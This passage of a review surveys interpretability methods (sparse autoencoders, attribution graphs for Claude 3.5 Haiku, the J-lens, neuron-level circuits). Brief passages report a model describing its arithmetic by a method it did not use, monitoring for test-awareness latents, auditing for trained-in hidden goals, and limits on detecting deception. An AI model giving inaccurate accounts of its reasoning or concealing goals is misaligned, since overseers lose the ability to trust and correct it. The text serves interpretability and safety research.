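A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it can't find a concept that nobody has thought of. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs have a mixed record because they are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. In one successful case, the DeepMind team used an SAE to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket, and corrected the data before running the main comparison. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar dataset flaws without using SAEs.

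Marks puts more weight on cases where labels can't separate two concepts. He and his colleagues studied a classifier that had learned to rely on gender when guessing people's professions from their biographies. They removed the latents that seemed related to gender, without needing any examples that broke the link between gender and profession. Later work showed that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, which Marks accepts as a sign that the task was easier than he had thought. Searching the training data was also a strong alternative to SAEs in an exercise where teams looked for a hidden goal that others had trained into a model.

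Some of the faults may be fixable. A Matryoshka SAE is trained as a series of nested dictionaries, and the smallest must reconstruct the activation on its own. A latent for "starts with S" in the smallest dictionary then has to stay active on "short", because that dictionary is too small to have a latent for every word. Smith and colleagues thought this change had substantially reduced both absorption and the merging of features into compounds.

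Anthropic still uses SAEs to investigate worrying behaviour. Its researchers look for latents that are active in a conversation, such as those for distress or for the model's awareness that it is being tested, and then use them to monitor other conversations. One practical difficulty, which Anthropic described in June 2026, is that even a short conversation can activate thousands of latents, many of which concern only grammar or particular words. To address this, it proposed averaging the residual stream over a whole turn of the conversation and training the SAE on the averages.

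In one example, Qwen, an open model, was asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and answered 95. The most active latents of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the top latent of the averaged SAE was about wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, found that the averaged latents described a turn more completely 77% of the time. But they were less specific. The judge could use them to pick the right turn out of ten 74% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary latents. Both scores measure how well the latents describe the conversation, so a latent that the model never uses could still score well.

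## How much of a large model's behaviour can circuit maps explain?

A dictionary of latents lists what may be present in a model's activations, but not how one latent leads to another. Anthropic's circuit tracing method connects the latents into an attribution graph, a map of how a model got from one prompt to one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024.

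### How to build an attribution graph

The first step is to replace the MLPs, whose neurons are hard to interpret. An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

imitated output of MLP k = W(1→k) f₁ + W(2→k) f₂ + … + W(k→k) fₖ

Here fⱼ is the list of latent strengths at layer j, and W(j→k) is the decoder from layer j to layer k. This design shortens the graphs. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", ordinary transcoders produced a path through seven layers of Copenhagen latents, each passing the same information to the next. The cross-layer version merged them into latents in the first layer. The largest cross-layer transcoder for Haiku had 30 million latents, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

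The imitation is imperfect, and its errors add up from layer to layer. The researchers therefore build a corrected copy of the model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and fix the copy's attention weights and layer normalisation divisors at the values from that run. At every layer and token, they also add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the imitated one. The copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the error terms guarantee this match, it is not evidence for the graph.

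With attention and normalisation frozen, the input to any latent is a plain sum. Each arrow in the graph has the value

strength of the source latent × weight from source to target

and the arrows into a latent add up to its total input. With invented numbers, the input to a latent that makes the model say "Austin" might be:

| Source | Strength | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
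| Texas | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Say a capital | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Dallas | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Error terms | | | 0.6 |

The total is 4.0, and 15% of it comes from error terms, which nobody can interpret.

Even a short prompt can produce a map with millions of arrows. A pruning algorithm keeps the latents that most influence the output, whether directly or indirectly. It typically removes nine tenths of the latents and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The researchers then label the remaining latents and group similar ones by hand.

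The graph describes the copy, and the original model may work differently. The researchers test a graph by changing a group of latents in the original model and checking whether the other latents and the output respond as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". As with the question about Lima and the sol, the model might first work out that the state is Texas, or it might recall a memorised answer directly.

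The graph contains an indirect route from Dallas to Austin and a weaker direct one. On the indirect route, Dallas latents activate Texas latents, and the word "capital" activates latents for saying a capital, which combine with the Texas latents to activate latents for saying "Austin". When the team suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents weakened, the latents for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the latents for saying a capital made the model produce words that were not capitals.

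In the most convincing test, the team ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the latents for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If Haiku had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, inserting California halfway through the computation should not have produced California's capital.

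These interventions are coarser than the graphs they test. The team changed whole groups of latents at once and often set them to negative values they would never normally take. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. Some of the agreement between latents is automatic, because the method holds earlier activations in place. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output, such as the Sacramento result.

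In broader checks, Ameisen and colleagues found that the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first latent in the original model. When they made the same change in the copy and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The match became much worse over more layers, so a graph is a fair guide to single steps but a poor one to long chains of them.

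### Rhymes and sums

The model Haiku completed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began, although Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose the rhyme only at the end of that line. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The planned word also affected the words before it, including "like". In 25 other poems, inserting a planned word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. These results explain how the model reached its rhymes, which people could not have learned from the output, but the team found planned words in only about half of the poems it examined.

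For 36 + 59, one group of latents gives an approximate sum, near 92. Another gives the last digit, 5, from the final 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the textbook method of carrying the 1, which is not the method in the graph.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this account by suppressing the latents for the final 6. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly separated the last digit from the rough size of the sum, but it did not predict the exact digit.

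### Coverage

The two papers report several measures of how much the method captures:

| Measure | Model | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replacement model predicts the same next token, without error terms | 18-layer research model | 50% |
| Error in imitating the MLPs | 18-layer research model | 11.5% |
| Error in imitating the MLPs | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Prompts on which graphs gave satisfying insight | Claude 3.5 Haiku | about 25% |

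Ameisen and colleagues measured the 50% figure on a deliberately difficult sample, using only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. The 25% figure is the researchers' own estimate, which they say is hard to quantify precisely.

Two more scores measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from latents or from the prompt. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt. In one example graph, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. Replacement was lower because the unexplained part grows with each step along a path. If each step is 80% explained, two steps in a row are 64% explained and three are 51%. Pruning also lowers completeness, which fell from 0.87 to 0.70 on another prompt when the graph was reduced from 236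 nodes to 55.

Some graphs miss the explanation because they treat attention weights as fixed. They can show which information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended to that information. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Haiku traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt". The older transformer circuits framework explains this step. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows the model copying the letter B, but not how it identified 1945 as the correct answer. In July 2025 Anthropic added the feature-based account of attention to its graphs to address this problem.

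In other cases, error terms hide the cause of a behaviour. When Haiku refused a request in scrambled spelling for password-stealing software, the team could not trace why, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. Graphs also leave out inactive latents by default, but a model may give a false answer because something switched off its "can't answer" latents. To find these latents, researchers have to compare the prompt with a similar one that activates them.

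Lindsey and colleagues describe their successes as "existence proofs" that certain mechanisms operate in certain contexts. They add that even these cases capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They also say that finding no sign of deception with their method would be only slight evidence that the model was safe, because the method could easily miss deception.

### From one prompt to many

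The attention weights, error terms and latent strengths in a graph all come from a single prompt. Changing one word of the prompt may change any of them, so the Dallas graph does not establish that Haiku answers every two-step question in two steps. Different latents can also serve the same function on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Larger dictionaries made the latents less general.

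Lindsey and colleagues did find some mechanisms that recur. One is the latent that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so the model can get the publication year of volume 36 by adding 36 to 1959, which gives 1995. Replacing this latent with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the model's answer to 1998. The researchers learned what the latent does from simple sums, and it had the expected effect in a citation.

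A more ambitious approach ignores particular prompts and reads the weights between latents directly. On two-digit addition this worked well, because Ameisen and colleagues could restrict the map to latents that were active on the 10,000 possible sums. Elsewhere, interference produces large weights between latents that never occur together. Many of the strongest connections to a latent for naming a game, for example, had no clear relation to games. The team therefore adjusted each weight by how often the two latents are active together:

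adjusted weight = weight × average(source × target) / average(target)

where "source" and "target" are the latents' strengths. This removes many meaningless connections, but it also hides inhibition. If one latent always switches another off, the two are never active together and the adjusted weight is zero.

In May 2026 Anthropic reported early results on whether these weights help predict what a latent does. When a model answers "What is the color of grass?", two of its latents seem to represent green. They respond to similar passages and promote similar words, but suppressing the first changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second doesn't change it. The adjusted weights connect the first latent to naming colours and the second to the colour codes used on web pages. The researchers inferred that the second latent should matter if someone asked for the code for green. When they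 suppressed it, the answer to that question changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

They repeated the exercise with ten groups of three to five similar latents. In each group, only one latent changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates in each group. A score of 0 means it always put the right one first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each latent | Score |
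| --- | --- |
| Passages that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Passages and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Passages and the latents it feeds into | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The connections help, but the first row matters more for judging earlier work, because most labels for latents come from such passages. Here, using the passages to identify which latent would affect the answer worked barely better than chance. The latents in each group were chosen to be easy to confuse, so the score would probably be better for latents that look less alike.

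### A workspace of unspoken words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* offers an account of the whole model. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), introduces the idea by comparison with the human brain. People can describe and deliberately use some of what their brains do, such as planning a trip to a shop, while other processes, such as adjusting their posture, run automatically. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, people can report information and reason with it when it enters a shared space that many specialised processes can read. *Verbalizable Representations* argues that language models have something with a similar function, and takes no position on whether they have experiences.

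Its main tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates an activation in the middle of a model into a ranked list of words. The Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. It gives the amount by which each entry of the final vector changes when someone slightly changes each entry of the stream at an earlier layer. The researchers calculate it for many pairs of positions in 1,000 texts and take the average:

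J = average of ∂(final vector at this or a later token) / ∂(stream at this token)

They do this once for each layer. To read an activation h, they multiply it by that layer's J and then treat the result as if it were the model's final vector:

word probabilities = softmax(W_U × norm(J h))

where norm is the model's last normalisation step. A word near the top of the list is one that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts. Averaging is important because a Jacobian from a single prompt would mix this general tendency with the use the model happens to make of the activation there.

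An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and so assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates. To see the difference, take an invented stream with two entries in which the final layer represents "web" as (1, 0) and "spider" as (0, 1). A middle layer has the activation (2, 1), and its average Jacobian is

J = [0.1 0.5; 0.9 0.2]

with a semicolon between the rows. The logit lens scores "web" at 2 and "spider" at 1. Multiplying by J first gives (0.7, 2.0), so "spider" comes out on top. In practice, the two methods agree in the last few layers, and the J-lens is more informative earlier on. In roughly the first third of a model, though, even its readouts are mostly noise.

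On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. This resembles the Dallas experiment, but the researchers also ran it on 50 two-step questions with randomly chosen replacements. The swap produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

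At most about 25 J-lens directions are meaningfully active in the stream at a time, and together they never explain more than 10% of the variance in the activations. To test whether these directions affect the model's answers more than the rest of the stream does, the researchers used a different method to find a vector for the intermediate concept, averaging activations over prompts that imply it. They then split this vector into a part made of J-lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the J-lens part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, although it held only 10% to 15% of the vector's variance. Swapping the remainder changed the answer as predicted in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers kept the J-lens part from changing in response.

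Other tasks bypass the workspace. When asked to name a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 names García Márquez. If "Spanish" is swapped for "French" in the workspace, it names Victor Hugo instead, but when asked to continue the passage, it still writes fluent Spanish. It can also break lines at the right width with no numbers in the J-lens readout, and changing the count in the workspace doesn't affect where it breaks them. When someone asks for the length of a line, the number appears in the readout, and swapping it changes the answer. Much of the computation involving the winding curve that Wes Gurnee and colleagues found for line lengths therefore seems to happen outside the workspace.

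The account also led to a risky prediction. If models reason with representations of things they might say, then changing what a model would say if interrupted should also change how it behaves without interruption. The researchers tested this by training a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in the original, uninterrupted situations, which it had not been trained on. Removing the new concepts from the workspace largely undid the improvement.

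This is the broadest account of a large model so far, but it is less detailed than an attribution graph. It can show that a model used "spider" to reach 8 without showing how the model got "spider" from "spins webs". The lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its directions are more useful in some places than others. When the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question, the predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

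The claim that automatic tasks bypass the workspace also risks being circular. The paper suggests that one could define automatic processing as whatever doesn't depend on the J-lens directions, which would make the claim true by definition. The claim is informative only if researchers can say beforehand which tasks are automatic, and the paper says this is not always obvious.

### Long answers and agents

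An attribution graph explains one output token, but a model may write thousands while working through a problem. The rhyme experiments extend somewhat beyond a single token, since a plan at one token affects a whole line. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence as its unit instead. One of its methods has a model continue its reasoning 100 times and compares the final answers it reaches with and without a given sentence. This identifies the sentences that matter in a long piece of reasoning, but it doesn't reveal the mechanism behind them because it treats the model as a black box.

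Agents are even harder to explain, because each action changes what the model sees next. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) examines Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, as it uses live websites. The model received a list of possible actions at each step, but 32.6% of the 2,071 actions it chose were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type in a search box that didn't exist.

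A linear probe could often detect such an error before the model wrote anything. Given one invalid action and one valid one, it rated the invalid one more suspicious about 80% of the time. Steering along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the invalid actions but made 7% of the valid ones invalid. At those rates, steering every action in a set of 1,000 would reduce the number of invalid ones from 326 to about 96.

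Searching for the responsible components was much less successful. The best combination of attention heads and MLP layers corrected 8.9% of the invalid actions but made 2.4% of the valid ones invalid, which would leave about 313 invalid actions in 1,000. Aghzal and colleagues did not use attribution graphs, so their results don't test that method directly, but the obstacles they found would affect most circuit methods.

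One obstacle to mapping circuits is that the source of a decision varies. In half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same value and could recover it from its own history when the researchers corrupted the list of actions. Patching showed that the list matters, but not which property of it leads to an error. Patching also needs two prompts that differ in one controlled way. The researchers tried to create such pairs by deleting the action the model had chosen, but this caused an invalid action in only 38% of cases. The two runs also diverged after one step, so later steps were no longer comparable.

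The researchers could predict and correct most of the agent's mistakes in one prompt format, but they could not say why the agent made them. The steering direction lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions, which suggests that it depends partly on the format. Sparse autoencoders that others had trained on the model revealed no interpretable latents behind the errors.

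## Are single neurons understandable after all?

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders became popular because researchers had given up on explaining models neuron by neuron. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". In 2026 several teams tried neurons again and explained far more of them than earlier studies had. The teams had better tools and studied newer models with a different kind of neuron.

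### How a gated neuron works

Most current open language models have gated MLPs. A neuron in a gated MLP reads the residual stream x through two lists of weights, g and u, and multiplies the two readings:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. Its value is close to z when z is large and close to zero when z is very negative, so the first reading works like a gate that lets the second one through or blocks it. The neuron then adds

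activation × w

to the stream, where w is a vector that belongs to that neuron. Training sets w, and it stays the same for every prompt. The neuron can add a lot of w, add a little, or subtract it, but it can't add a different vector for a different topic.

| Gate reading | Second reading | Activation | Effect on the stream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2 | 7.86 | adds a lot of w |
| 4 | −2 | −7.86 | subtracts a lot of w |
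| −4 | 2 | −0.14 | almost none |
| −4 | −2 | 0.14 | almost none |

A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, but a gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative or strongly positive. Suppose a positive activation raises the score of "hot" and lowers the score of "cold". A negative activation then does the reverse, so the neuron promotes "hot" on some inputs and "cold" on others. A researcher who mixes both kinds of input in one list may conclude that the neuron is polysemantic, although each sign has a single meaning. Recent studies therefore describe each sign, or pole, separately.

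The website *Neuron Persona Library* demonstrates the two poles by asking Qwen3-8B "Who are you?" twice for each of its 442,368 MLP neurons, once with a large multiple of the neuron's w added to the stream and once with it subtracted. In about 4% of the replies, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus. The added vectors were about as long as the stream, so the replies show what these directions can do at extreme strength, not what the neurons normally do.

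### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier comparisons between neurons and SAEs were often unfair to neurons. Many used the entries of an MLP's output vector as the "neurons", but each entry is a weighted sum of contributions from every neuron in the layer.

The team compared the options on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to find a circuit and 40 more to test it. They ranked neurons by

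contribution = change in activation between the two sentences × effect of each unit of activation on the preference

and kept only the highest-ranked ones, setting all the others to their average activations. A good circuit preserves the model's preference when it is the only part left intact, and the preference disappears when someone removes it.

Circuits of real neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by estimating each neuron's contribution more accurately. Their method, much like attribution graphs, holds the attention weights and some other nonlinear steps at their values on the prompt. With it, about 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores. Because the method doesn't use a second network to imitate the model, it has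 no error terms.

The team also repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of the same model. They found 257 neurons that contributed heavily to "Austin" and picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron could change the answer from the capital to the state.

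A different model, studied with different units, seems to take the same steps, which is impressive. But the researchers knew which groups to look for, set 234 neurons aside, and chose the steering strength for each group. Steering the "state" group, one of the six, didn't change the model's top answer. The experiment is good evidence that the model uses the idea of Texas to arrive at the answer "Austin", but weaker evidence that these six groups are the whole mechanism.

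### The car among the dogs

A circuit can be small even if its neurons have other, unrelated jobs on other prompts. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that most neurons don't have such unrelated jobs. From early checks on Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have a single main job, though these often also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

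Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability products. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI has discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. These commercial interests are a reason to wait for independent checks, and Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis. He adds that the 90% depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines.

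His main explanation for neurons that still look tangled is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond to more things during training, each developing from an earlier one. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its responses were arbitrary. This account is weak because a short chain of associations can connect almost any two topics. To make the 90% figure testable, researchers would need to decide what counts as related before they look at a neuron, and use raters who don't know which result would support the theory.

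Cammarata also rejects the example that introduced many researchers to superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a neuron for cars in the image classifier InceptionV1. It had strong connections to several neurons in the next layer that otherwise responded to dogs. They concluded that the network had spread the car across the dog neurons to save space, and that later neurons could recover it from the combination. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, which would mean the network wasn't storing the car there for later use. He knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

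This is a good objection, because storing something is useful only if a later part of the model can retrieve it. It also applies to the early-layer neurons in Pythia that together pick out "social security". A probe can read the phrase from their combined activations, but to answer the objection, researchers would have to find a later part of the model that does the same. The objection doesn't apply to the toy networks, which recover the features they store.

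InceptionV1 provides a more direct test of whether networks combine unrelated concepts in one neuron because they have too few neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained new versions of the same size on the same data, but with architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, and 99% to 100% of their last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. He also varied the network's size by a factor of 300. Neurons in smaller networks represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated ones.

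Lack of room therefore can't be the main reason the original last layer was so hard to read. The contrast with the toy networks also makes sense, because their features were mostly independent of one another and there were no similar ones to merge, whereas a real network can treat a hatchback and an estate car as the same thing. But this result may not extend to language models. InceptionV1 sorts images into about 1,000 classes and has 1,024 neurons in its last layer, while a language model has to deal with far more concepts.

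### Predicting activations from descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, also from Goodfire, reports more systematic tests. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small MLPs called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. One more expert, the shared expert, processes every token.

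For every token, the team kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If the loss had been 2 nats, this would reduce the typical probability of the right token by about 6%. Particular skills may have suffered more than this average, but the result suggests that most weak activations matter little to most predictions.

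Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's activations by circuit, meaning the earlier neurons that cause them and the later neurons they affect. They call these groups modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that was far more important than the rest, though the team acknowledges that some neurons are polysemantic.

Next they had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write short descriptions of them. They tested the descriptions in three ways:

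- A judge model used the description to decide whether a neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- A model predicted a neuron's activation on each token from its description. Using these predictions in place of a removed neuron repaired 73% of the damage that such a repair could at best undo.
- A model used the description to write new text, which activated the neuron more strongly than any passage in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

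The first test is easy to pass. If a neuron responds only to Colorado, the description "American places" is far too broad, but it would usually distinguish a passage about Colorado from a random one about cooking or tax law. The second test requires more precision, although it covers only strong activations. The third is the most impressive because the descriptions led to inputs that nobody had seen before, as a fruitful explanation should.

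Even a description that passes all three tests mostly covers what activates the neuron. In Anthropic's grass-colour experiment, similar SAE latents differed in their effects, and the passages that activated them barely helped in finding that difference.

### One neuron for two Johns

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine each neuron's output, the vector it adds to the stream. They use the J-lens, which translates a vector into the words it makes the model more likely to say.

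One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active on seemingly unrelated questions, some about a password-cracking tool and others about the fourth Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel's author is John, and the neuron promotes "John" in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. The neuron's strong activations are negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector w, and someone who looked only at w would get the neuron's meaning wrong.

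A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so its output at one pole could be tangled only if that vector combined several concepts. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. This makes it easier to compare a neuron in layer 10 with one in layer 25.

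These results are compatible with the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, because they concern what a neuron adds rather than what activates it. What it adds is arguably the better thing to study, since later layers receive only that and not the reason the neuron was active. But a neuron might contribute something the J-lens doesn't show, such as a signal that affects which positions a later attention head attends to.

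Facts are harder to isolate. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. In a hypothetical example, the answer "John" to a question about the Gospel might come partly from neurons for the apostles, partly from neurons for the New Testament, and partly from neurons that promote "John" directly. A researcher could understand each contribution and still be unable to remove the fact by switching off any one of them. Similarly, when researchers removed the main heads in GPT-2 small's name circuit, backup heads took over.

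*Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) offers a reason to work with groups of neurons instead of single neurons. Its method looks for small sets of neurons that are active together and links each set to the inputs that activate it. In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these sets worked better for steering the model than SAE latents or a strong method that uses labelled examples. Related concepts also shared some of their neurons. These results are compatible with each neuron having one function, but they suggest that a concept people care about often needs several neurons.

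### How many neurons a model needs

Goodfire's figure of 92.2% comes from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and 17 of them were dense, meaning that they use the whole MLP for every token. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so the number needed went up:

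| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure looks less extreme once one includes the shared expert, which Goodfire left untouched. On that count, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. By ranking all the active neurons together, one can reduce this to 12%.

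Expert neurons may look selective partly because the router chooses which tokens they receive. In two mixture-of-experts models, these neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm, the neurons looked almost as selective. This may not apply to the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

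The gap between 286,000 neurons and the 100 or so that control a verb is partly due to the experiments using different tests. Arora and colleagues measured only the choice between two forms of one verb and left the other neurons at their average activations. inneratom-ai set the other neurons to zero and measured the model's whole prediction on ordinary text. A full explanation of even one token would therefore involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, although a short list can explain a particular choice.

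### What is left of superposition

The case for superposition began with neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, so finding neurons with one clear function weakens it. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because it also applies to the residual stream, where dimensions are much scarcer. Qwen3-8B has 442,368 MLP neurons that all write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, or 108 neurons per dimension. Even if every neuron has one clear function, their output vectors can't all be at right angles. Unless most of the neurons duplicate one another, the stream has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions.

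Linda Linsefors (2026) defends roughly this combination of views in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Linsefors expects that well-trained models, when short of capacity, will compress features in the stream but not in their neurons, because compression is needed more in the stream and using it in both places would cause too much interference. Splitting a model's weights into parts also revealed fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons, which would be surprising if each neuron served many features.

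Superposition could also survive inside the neurons in another way. In the toy networks with hidden neurons, many neurons had one strong feature and several weaker ones. Studies that look only at strong activations would describe such a neuron as clean, so the result of removing weak activations matters more here than the descriptions do. Loss rose by 2.9%, which suggests that the weaker features contribute a little in total. However, removing rare features would barely raise the average loss even if the model used them.

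Overlap in the stream also affects how neurons interact. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64. If 1,000 unrelated neurons each add a vector of length 1, their combined effect on a later neuron that reads one direction is typically

√1000 / 64 ≈ 0.49

which is about half the effect of a single neuron that writes exactly in that direction. Many of the connections between clearly labelled neurons may therefore be accidental. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still regard neurons as polysemantic, but their main point holds either way: even with a perfect list of features, interference would remain in the weights that connect them. They study this in a one-layer transformer by measuring how much each connection affects the output and whether it helps or harms the model's predictions.

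### From labels to behaviour

A complete set of descriptions for Qwen3-8B would be a parts list with 884,736 entries, one for each pole of each neuron. Engineers know exactly what every transistor in the MOS 6502 does, but that alone doesn't explain how the chip runs Donkey Kong. To explain a behaviour, researchers also need to know how the parts work together, including the attention heads that decide which information reaches each neuron. The Dallas circuit explains some of this, but for a question whose likely steps people could guess beforehand.

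In a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters argues that the results depend on the text researchers use. People want interpretability to help with unexpected behaviour, so the important cases are prompts unlike ordinary documents. The reply lists several worth testing, including nonsense, jailbreaks, system prompts, and sequences with an invented pattern that the model must work out as it reads. If a description based on ordinary web pages still predicted a neuron's activations on these prompts, we would have much better reason to trust it when a model misbehaves.

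The nearest thing to such a test so far is *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which tries neurons on practical safety tasks in open models. Neurons were generally better than keyword search at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Shone and Dunlap then studied models trained to forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the forgetting methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the neurons helped to show how it was hidden.

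## Does splitting up the weights work better than splitting up the activations?

Activations are the results of a model's computation, and the weights are what computes them. Sparse autoencoders split up the results, so researchers still have to work out how the weights turn one latent into another. Parameter decomposition starts from the other end and splits the weights themselves into parts, in the hope that each part is one mechanism. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, ask for parts that are:

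- **Faithful:** they add up to the original weights.
- **Minimal:** the model needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- **Simple:** each involves as little machinery as possible.

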